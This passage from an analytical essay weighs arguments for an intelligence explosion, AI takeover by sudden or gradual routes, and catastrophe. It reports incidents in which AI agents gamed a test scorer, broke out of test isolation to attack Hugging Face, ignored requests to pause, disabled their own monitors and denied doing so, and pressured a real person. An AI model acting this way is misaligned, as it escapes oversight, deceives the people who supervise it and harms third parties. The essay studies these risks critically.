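If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take a finite amount of time. For r = 2, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, for a total of about 41 months. If r is below 1, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

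Capability will not become infinite after 41 months, so the model must break down before then. Thorstad describes an earlier model that failed this way. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the faster-than-exponential growth of the world's population, and their model gave an infinite population by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the projections Thorstad cites show the population leveling off at around 11 billion.

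*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a reason to expect the breakdown fairly early. The model treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds, because they have to design and train one system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot become infinite at any date. In Chalmers's example of machines that double in speed, the total time stays below four years only because each generation takes half as long as the one before.

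Suppose r = 2 and each doubling needs a new training run of at least three months. Doubling times shrink to three months by the fifth doubling and then stay there. From that point growth is only exponential, although capability still multiplies by sixteen every year. Ord thinks growth could plausibly follow a course like this, accelerating as machines take over the research, then continuing exponentially at machine speed, and finally reaching a plateau. He doubts that generation times can come close to zero. Some kinds of improvement, such as a new technology for making chips, take decades. Others take seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and would soon run out if the rest stayed the same.

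Acceleration alone can also lead to several outcomes. If capability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on, it would eventually exceed any exponential curve but would still be finite at every date.

### Harder ideas and narrow bottlenecks

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines could approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing rapidly. He argues that sustained growth at such rates is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs extraordinary evidence.

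Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. Thorstad has in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) considered a more modest claim, that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technical progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They typically gave the argument for this a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. A claim that many researchers find about as likely as not is hard to dismiss as extraordinary, though they can be wrong about the future of their own field.

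Thorstad's best evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, so companies needed far more labour and capital to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Thorstad expects the productivity of AI research to fall too, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

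He is probably right, but the feedback model already takes this into account. For any value of r, each doubling needs more research than the last, and the outcome depends on whether AI systems supply research faster than it gets harder. Chips are a surprisingly bad example for Thorstad. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplied the number of transistors by about three million, while research effort grew only about eighteenfold, which corresponds to an r of about 5 in the model. If chips had done the research in proportion to their transistors, progress would have accelerated enormously. However, chips do not do research in proportion to their transistors, and part of the extra effort was capital, which thinking alone cannot replace.

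Bottlenecks can also slow research, even when ideas are plentiful. If a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be reduced, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. Thorstad's examples of slow steps include mining materials, building factories and generating energy. He thinks at least one such bottleneck will probably remain, which would be enough to slow the whole process.

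A tenfold acceleration would still squeeze a decade of progress into a year. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad's objections are far more damaging to the strong version, because growth over many orders of magnitude has to get past every bottleneck in turn.

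Davidson's co-author also debated with a reader whether twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research. The reader argued that copies of one system are clones, and that a company staffed entirely by copies of its best engineer would share all her blind spots. The co-author answered that copies could retrain and come up with new ideas. Human hiring has diminishing returns too, because a firm that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. This reply is good for a few hundred copies but less convincing for the millions that the feedback model requires.

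Physical limits must end the growth eventually. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. That gives some reason to think machines could become much more intelligent than humans, but not to think present methods will achieve this. Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and that training data lacks much of the information some skills require.

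### What capability measures

The model treats capability as a single number, but nobody has agreed on what that number should measure. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million. Thorstad thinks few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling of oil reserves. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

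But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points gives odds of about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is linear progress measured by rating and exponential progress measured by odds, and both are natural measures. So neither a steady rise in chess ratings nor a steep curve on some other scale can show whether intelligence is growing slowly or exploding.

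Chalmers anticipated the problem and admits that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a logarithm of that measure. He therefore drops intelligence from the argument, which then requires only an ability that increases the power to create systems with more of that ability, and other important abilities that rise with it. In his example, if each system is a better programmer than its maker and can write a still better one, programming ability will explode, whether or not it counts as intelligence.

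The effect on the world depends on which other abilities improve along with programming ability. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would improve with it than that happiness would, and he leaves open how many others would. An explosion in programming ability alone would make software extremely good, but machines might still fall short of humans in many other abilities.

Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, although its success rate has only reached 100%.

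### How much of AI research AI now does

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete about half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon is a widely used measure of AI progress and resembles the time between mistakes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that time horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete projects that would take an expert several months.

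However, METR's longest tasks take a person only 16 hours, and the organisation warns against using the current tests to estimate anything longer. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, five doublings beyond that limit. The forecast therefore depends on a trend continuing through a range that nobody can yet measure. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a system is perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests. The system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

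AI companies also provide evidence from real research, but they report it themselves. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

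The rise from 1% to 26% in a few months is striking, but if every part of the work is necessary and AI did 26% of it instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over at least half of the work. The real effect could be larger if researchers changed their plans to make more use of what AI does well, and smaller if they had to spend time checking its work. They often have to check it because, as Chan and colleagues report, current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

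Full automation would be a much bigger change. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to one working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

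Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up depends on r. Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. Chan and colleagues rely on these estimates and calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

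These estimates of r are uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each subfield, which is about as rough a measure as Sotos's count of biologists. Their data also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so they may have attributed gains to better ideas that came from more computing power. That would make their estimates of r too high. The estimates might also be too low, because most estimates of r ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and because one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones can.

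The estimate of a year and a half also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The averages that Chan and colleagues use imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, though they warn that researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, as in the minimal model, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration after about 23 months instead of 17. If it raised the pace by only 41%, the acceleration would take about 44 months. All three are fast by historical standards, but the slowest leaves more than twice as long to respond as the fastest.

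Computing power may be a more serious obstacle than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs to the same degree. Researchers can sometimes use small experiments to predict what will work at a larger scale, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far such predictions can extend. They cite a theoretical result by Davidson and others, in which AI overcomes the bottleneck created by hard-to-automate tasks if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. Nobody has the data to say which tasks will stay hard to automate.

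In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues addressed the strength of the feedback more directly by asking when AI would speed up its own progress enough to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the gains from automation have not reached that threshold, but newer systems are probably getting close. This judgement comes from people with unusual access and some interest in the answer, since Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

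Outsiders can't check it yet, because those companies hold most of the relevant data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people and computing power. Ord would also have them report how long each new system takes to train, because a fall in that time could be an early sign that the feedback was getting faster.

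## How autonomous systems could take control

Faster AI research would not by itself cause people to lose control, even if it sped up as much as Chan and colleagues think possible. A machine could be better at mathematics than any human and still do nothing except answer questions. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore examine how a system's abilities turn into actions. This depends on what people allow the system to do, what they connect it to, how long it runs and who supervises it. They conclude that self-improving AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

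The usual argument for a takeover adds four premises:

1. AI systems will act on goals over long periods.
2. Their goals will differ from ours.
3. Gaining power will serve those goals.
4. People will be unable to stop or correct them.

A sudden takeover needs all four. A gradual one can do without the third, and with only a weak version of the second.

### Acting on goals over long periods

Companies have a reason to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. An agent that chooses a step, checks the result and carries on saves much more labour than an assistant that needs approval for every step. An agent has a goal if it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, whether or not it is conscious.

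Working on a task for a week is very different from pursuing an aim for decades. Most tasks end, and a company could get much of the benefit of AI from systems that finish a task and stop. Such a system might do a lot of damage while working, but it would have no reason to hold on to power afterwards. Long-term aims are more plausible in systems that do work with no natural end, such as running a company or defending a country.

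### Goals that differ from ours

Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it to score well on some measure. The system may learn to pursue the score itself, or something else that coincided with high scores in training.

The best objection is that a small difference in goals might do only a little harm. Sienicki and Sienicki prove a version of this. If the system's valuation of every available course of action is within ε of its value by human standards, the one the system chooses is at most 2ε worse by human standards than the best one, because the system can underrate the best option by at most ε and overrate its own choice by at most ε. For example, if its valuations on a scale from 0 to 100 are never off by more than one point, its choice is at most two points worse than the best option.

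The proof requires the error to be small for every available option, but developers can measure it only for the behaviour they test. Suppose a company rewards a system for high customer ratings. In ordinary conversations, the system gets good ratings by providing good service. But if it is clever enough to fake the ratings, it has an option that scores very high by its own standard, even though people would consider it very bad. More capable systems find more options like this. It is therefore reasonable to expect some difference between a system's goals and people's, but nobody knows how large it would be.

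### Whether power serves most goals

Most misbehaviour by AI does not threaten anyone's control over the future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, focuses on a kind that could, in which systems actively try to gain and keep power in ways their designers did not intend. The instrumental convergence hypothesis holds that a system that plans strategically in pursuit of a flawed goal will seek power by default, because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal.

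Alexander Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that under fairly broad conditions, most goals give a system reason to avoid being shut down. For example, suppose a system can bring about any one of *n* + 1 final outcomes. One is shutdown, and the system can reach the other *n* only by staying on. If its goal gives each outcome a random value from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is the best outcome with probability 1/(*n* + 1). With 99 alternatives, staying on is better for 99% of such goals.

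However, training doesn't produce goals at random. Developers can favour systems that accept shutdown, and a system whose goal is to do what its operator asks would rate shutdown highly whenever the operator wanted it. The share of possible goals that favour staying on is therefore weak evidence of which goals training produces.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the hypothesis, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. A system that books flights might do better with a larger budget, but it would hardly benefit from overthrowing a government, which would be difficult and risky. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general proof, but points out that critics have found a lack of support for the hypothesis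 rather than evidence against it. The paper adds that the hypothesis, even if true, implies a serious risk of catastrophe only if developers find it hard to remove the tendency to seek power before releasing a system, and if superhuman agents that seek power together are able to do catastrophic harm.

It is plausible that capable systems will often seek more access than people gave them. But a takeover requires them to seek enough power to overrule humanity, and it is much harder to argue that they would.

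### Whether people could stop it

People would naturally try to turn off a dangerous machine. Turner argues that a machine more intelligent than any person can anticipate this, since a person can, and prepare for it.

A system that can foresee a shutdown may still be unable to prevent it. To survive, it would need computers and electricity that its operators could not reach, or people willing to protect it. Intelligence might help it get these, but would not guarantee them.

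People also have to notice the problem in time, agree on what to do and accept the harm their response may cause. Switching off a system could kill people if hospitals and power grids depended on it, and switching off one copy would achieve little if others were running in many countries. The fourth premise therefore depends at least as much on how people deploy AI as on how intelligent it is.

The speed of development also matters. Suppose systems with important new abilities come into use every three months, but developers and governments need a year to assess each one and put safeguards in place. Four generations would arrive before the safeguards for the first were ready. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that this need not be dangerous if existing restrictions cover the new abilities, or if people delay each release until its safeguards are ready.

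### The sudden route

In the familiar picture of a takeover, an AI system with the wrong goals behaves well during testing because its developers would correct it if it didn't. People come to trust it and give it more access. It gathers resources outside their control and acts openly only once it expects to win. A large group of systems could do the same. Copies of one model have the same training, so they would probably respond to a situation in similar ways, which would make it easier for them to cooperate.

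An intelligence explosion would make a sudden takeover more likely to succeed, because one system or group could become far more capable than its overseers and rivals. Without such an explosion, a system that tried to seize control would face people helped by other AI systems of similar ability. Those systems might join the attempt instead of resisting it, but they might also have conflicting goals, and any of them could expose the plan.

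The need for long deception is another weak point in this scenario, because a system and every copy of it would have to hide their aims through every test. Less capable systems would probably try to take control too early and fail, which would warn people. The warning would help only if people recognised it and acted on it.

### The gradual route

People could also lose control without any system trying to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A more important reason, they argue, is that economies and governments need people. Payments for labour make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies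 have had a limit, because they depended on the survival of the communities that held them.

If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, they lose the leverage that came from being needed. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to competitors that use AI. A government that keeps slow human decision-makers in its army fears a rival that has replaced its own with AI. Once taxes on AI companies fund the state, its leaders have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, much as some governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their populations. And if people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which makes it harder to give the work back to humans.

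None of this requires AI to improve ever faster. Suppose firms that leave their decisions to machines grow faster than firms run by people, by a constant *s* per year. After *t* years, the ratio of machine-run to human-run business has grown by a factor of

e^(*st*).

If machine-run firms start with 1% of the market and *s* is 0.2, they have half of it after 23 years and 99% after 46. If *s* is 0.05, reaching those shares takes 92 and 184 years. The machines don't have to improve for this to happen, as long as they keep their advantage.

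The most obvious objection is that people would notice and pass laws to prevent this. In the model, a tax or regulation that made *s* negative would reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that gain from automation would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a country that restricted automation would fall behind the others. Some remedies would also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state gave everyone an income from the profits of AI, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

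Another objection is that people would still own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison shows that owners can lose power, but the entrepreneurs who gained it were also people.

Not all oil states support the argument either. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions might survive the loss of their economic foundation, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still prevent the outcome, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind also assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. A war or a long setback would give people time to reconsider,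 and might force them to do some of the work themselves again.

The gradual argument is more convincing about why people would lose influence if nobody needed their work than about why they could never regain it.

### Severe disruption and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis, dated October 2026, treats permanence as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. If a group of AI agents shut down the world's payment systems for a month, the damage would be enormous and people might die, but survivors could repair the systems and change the rules. To show that such an attack would cause an existential catastrophe, one would also have to explain why nobody could recover from it.

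People might permanently lose control to autonomous systems without any disaster, even while they are well fed and content. However much work they delegate, they keep control if they can still challenge the systems' decisions, change the systems' goals and replace the systems. The loss is permanent only if they cannot do these things and have no realistic way to regain the ability.

The two possibilities need separate terms in any estimate of risk. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation that involves AI, and let E be an existential outcome. If Q is the chance that humanity avoids E after C has happened, then

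P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates of these risks, but invented numbers can illustrate them. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, humanity would avoid an existential outcome in 95% of such cases, and there is a 1% chance of losing control permanently without a catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%, and halving the chance of a catastrophe would reduce it only to 1.25%. Preventing catastrophes might therefore leave much of the danger in place.

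### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of them got around these restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public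 can use.

Investigators inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on them looked for another way to pass. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. An automated review of 100 agents that took part during the busiest hour found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The version OpenAI used did not actually check their methods, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

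The agents divided up the work, followed instructions from a few coordinators and passed on their notes before they stopped running. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. They also ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other's work. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task or possibly unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access, but the investigators found none that alerted a human.

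The attack slowed before anyone deliberately stopped it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process ended these agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them wrote that their access no longer worked and that they would wait.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents then turned to the company's own network and gained full administrative control of a research cluster. A security alert exposed them on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs. It later isolated the research model and delayed some of its training.

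People could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Their repairs accidentally erased the board, and agents had built another by 8 July.

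The independent investigation has limits. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the company's safeguards and the later break-in to its own network. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found no sign that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

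### Which premises the incidents support

The attack is strong evidence that agents can act without authorisation and coordinate on a large scale, both of which matter for the sudden route. The investigators think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a long time.

The incident gives weaker support to the premise about long-term goals. Some agents ran for days, and the group's work outlasted many of its members, but they were all trying to pass a test. The coordinator with the most influence over the earlier work seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once the attack no longer looked useful. The agents' goals did differ from OpenAI's, since they pursued a passing score by means their instructions ruled out. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face nevertheless concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune,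 2026).

Some evidence also supports the idea that agents seek power as a means to an end. In the review of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining access to shared systems or login details. But training may have taught them this habit directly. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. If so, the cause was a fault in the training, and better training might fix it. None of the agents is known to have sought power over people or the future, as a takeover would require.

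Later disclosures make the attack look less like an isolated accident. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report from October, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list. In one, a model kept its access to an organisation's internal system after its changes had been undone, and did not tell its evaluators what it had done. Agents from other companies have also misbehaved. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

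People have had trouble correcting and monitoring such systems. During an exercise meant to stay inside a simulated network, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to put pressure on a real software maintainer. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes two cases in early October in which agents weakened the systems meant to monitor them. One agent switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team, and the other removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied doing so. OpenAI does not know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

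These incidents show that agents sometimes ignore correction and make themselves harder to supervise, but not that people would be unable to stop them. Some critics blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the July attack as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had the means to catch the agents but was not using them in its own tests. The claim is less reassuring because OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

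In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the July attack in the words of the title. His description is fair because for days OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing and so could not direct them. But the attack was not a takeover, which has to last, because OpenAI regained control soon after it noticed.

The attack provides little evidence about whether agents would resist shutdown. Several agents agreed to end their own runs early to help the group, including one that could have continued for a long time. This is evidence against the idea that every capable agent will try to preserve itself. It is less reassuring when agents work as a group, because the group can continue after any one of them stops. Nobody has yet seen what such a group would do if it knew that people were about to shut down all of its members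 and it could prevent it.

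## The argument that small-scale misuse could set progress back for decades

Self-destruction and takeover both become more likely as technology improves, at least according to most of the arguments for them. A lesser disaster might interrupt the improvement before either happens. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Causing a limited catastrophe takes less capability than ending civilisation.
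2. More people will be able to cause one, and sooner, so a limited catastrophe will probably come first.
3. It will stop technical progress for decades.
4. While progress stands still, nobody will build the weapons or AI systems that self-destruction or a singularity would require.

### Why the smaller catastrophe might come first

Killing everyone is extremely hard. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time. Ending civilisation would take less, but still far more than crippling one industry or city.

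The first step is weaker where the damage doesn't depend on the attacker's effort. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so someone who meant to cause a local outbreak could cause a global one. For decades, the nuclear powers have also been able to devastate civilisation, so a total catastrophe could happen without anyone acquiring new abilities.

If the number of people able to cause a catastrophe is growing, the group that could cause a limited one will reach any given size before the group that could end civilisation. Suppose that a hundred times as many people could cause a setback as could end civilisation, and that both numbers double every two years. The smaller group would then take about 13 years to reach the larger group's current size. If both numbers doubled every three months, it would take only 20 months.

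Shovelain and Turchin conclude that global risks could be "self-limiting" in this way. They define a smaller global catastrophe as one that can stop technological progress without causing human extinction, and they expect most biological catastrophes to fit this definition. The definition applies whether or not civilisation later rebuilds, so it covers more than temporary setbacks. It includes what Nell Watson calls W-risks, in which civilisation may never restart because it has already used up the easily accessible resources.

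The abstract presents self-limitation as a finding of the model, but none of the draft's equations includes the size of a catastrophe or lets one catastrophe interrupt the growth that leads to the next. Shovelain and Turchin instead rely on two borrowed ideas. The first is that a pandemic can limit itself, because people keep their distance and the most active spreaders die. This may explain why an outbreak would end, but not why research would stop. The second is an estimate that smaller catastrophes are about two to three times as probable as larger ones.

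### Where the estimate comes from

Shovelain and Turchin credit this ratio to *Apocalypse When?* (2009), in which the physicist Willard Wells bases his forecasts partly on how long humanity and civilisation have already survived. They don't explain how he reached it.

It may be another way of expressing his odds of survival. *Apocalypse how?* (Wells, 2010), a chapter of the same book, puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at roughly 70%, counting conscious machines as possible descendants. *Apocalypse When?* (Popescu, 2009), a report on a talk Wells gave at the University of California, San Diego, gives the odds as about 7 to 3. Wells said in the talk that the species would survive only if a cataclysm wiped out civilisation, because this would also destroy the technology with which people could exterminate themselves. If he was right, the odds that such a cataclysm comes before extinction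 are also about 7 to 3, a ratio of 2.3, which is within Shovelain and Turchin's range.

If this is the source, the "smaller" catastrophe is enormous, since Wells spoke of an event that might be "doomsday for 4 billion people". Civilisation would collapse, so the event would count as self-destruction if people caused it. We can learn very little from it about whether a small attack could stop progress.

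Wells's method is also open to doubt. He compared the survival of humanity with that of businesses and stage productions, because none of them has a fixed lifespan and all can outlast their individual members. A computer science student in the audience objected that Wells could have chosen many other data sets that would have contradicted him. Popescu also reports that Wells gave the human race a half-life of 8.6 billion "people-centuries". A population of eight billion would reach that in about 107 years. This is hard to reconcile with a 70% chance of surviving for many centuries, unless a cataclysm soon reduces the danger or the half-life refers to civilisation rather than the human race.

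Even if the ratio is accurate, it is only limited reassurance. If a smaller catastrophe is two to three times as likely as a larger one every year, the larger one still comes first between a quarter and a third of the time.

The ratio depends on how much smaller the smaller catastrophe is, so there is no good reason to expect one fixed value. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a power law in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times as rare. Under that law, a ratio of two to three would fit a smaller catastrophe with between a quarter and a tenth as many deaths as the larger one. If it had a thousandth as many, the ratio would be about 27. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a power law that researchers fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist incidents over fifty years, and argues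 that even evidence this good is nowhere near enough to estimate the risk of extinction. The direction of the claim is believable, since small disasters are generally more common than large ones, but the specific ratio has little support.

### Many small attacks at once

Shovelain and Turchin make an exception to their conclusion for the case where the number of dangerous actors grows very quickly. Many smaller catastrophes could then happen at the same time and together amount to a global one. They cite earlier work by Turchin and others on a "multipandemic", in which many people each release a virus that would not be catastrophic by itself.

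The speed of growth matters because governments need time to react. Suppose that the rate of small attacks doubles every *d* years, and that governments take *T* years after the first attack to cut off access to the technology. By the median date of the first attack, the expected number of attacks is about 0.7. That number doubles every *d* years, so the expected number of further attacks before the cut-off is

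0.7(2^(*T*/*d*) − 1).

If governments need two years to respond, and attacks double every two years, they can expect 0.7 further attacks in that time. If attacks double every six months, they can expect about ten, and if every three months, nearly 180. Small catastrophes therefore limit the danger, by serving as warnings, only if people respond faster than the number of attackers grows.

### Three ways to stop progress

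The third step is the hardest to defend because it depends on a limited catastrophe having an almost unlimited effect on technology. This might happen in three ways, which require attacks of very different sizes.

The most direct way small-scale misuse could set back progress is by destroying the people, equipment and knowledge that progress depends on. A small attack can destroy a laboratory or kill a research team, but researchers elsewhere usually know the same things, and books and computers hold many copies of the results. To erase a technique, an attacker would have to reach nearly everyone who understood it and nearly every record of it, which a small attack could not do.

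An attack could also cut the supply chains and funding that progress needs, while leaving most people and buildings unharmed. Advanced research relies on electricity, specialised parts and trade, and, as Manheim argued, a single failure can spread through systems that depend on each other. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) considers coordinated physical or cyber attacks, solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion as possible causes of widespread power failure. It estimates that protecting the world's grids against the pulse and solar storms would cost around $100 billion, and that protecting them against cyberattacks would cost more. That is small compared with the losses, but according to the paper, governments are unlikely to pay it.

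How long the interruption lasted would depend on what people could still make. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a review of how well different regions might withstand a global catastrophe, reports that a country with a large industrial base could convert some of its industry to make replacement parts it could no longer import. It could also convert paper mills and breweries to produce food. These measures would keep people alive but take factories and engineers away from research, and a country could feed itself for years without being able to make advanced computer chips.

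Of the possible causes of a setback, bans and public rejection require the smallest attack, because fear can spread much further than damage. They can also stop growth directly. Shovelain and Turchin suggest that smaller catastrophes might persuade countries to hand power to a "global risk prevention committee", which would license a limited number of people to use dangerous technologies. They think this system would have to cover the whole world, because any territory left out would attract the dangerous research.

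But a licensing system that kept dangerous tools away from most people while letting a few approved laboratories continue could prevent misuse and still permit a singularity. Restrictions would set progress back for decades only if they halted research in every capable country and outlasted the governments that imposed them. Von Neumann, Vinge and Chalmers all doubted that bans could overcome the advantage of breaking them. The best evidence on this question is how governments and the public have responded to past accidents and attacks.

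### How much loss adds up to decades

Simple arithmetic shows why growth itself has to stop. Suppose that a share *s* of something survives a disaster, that nothing grows for *D* years, and that growth then resumes at a rate *g* per year. The time needed to regain the old level is

*D* + ln(1/*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

The table shows the second part of this sum, as if growth resumed at once. The growth rates are illustrations rather than forecasts.

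| Loss | Growth afterwards | Years to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|
| Half of economic output | 2% a year | 35 |
| Half of economic output | 7% a year | 10 |
| Nine tenths of AI computing power | Fivefold each year | 1.4 |
| Nine tenths of AI computing power | Doubling each year | 3.3 |
| Nine tenths of AI computing power | 10% a year | 24 |
| All but a billionth of AI computing power | Fivefold each year | 13 |

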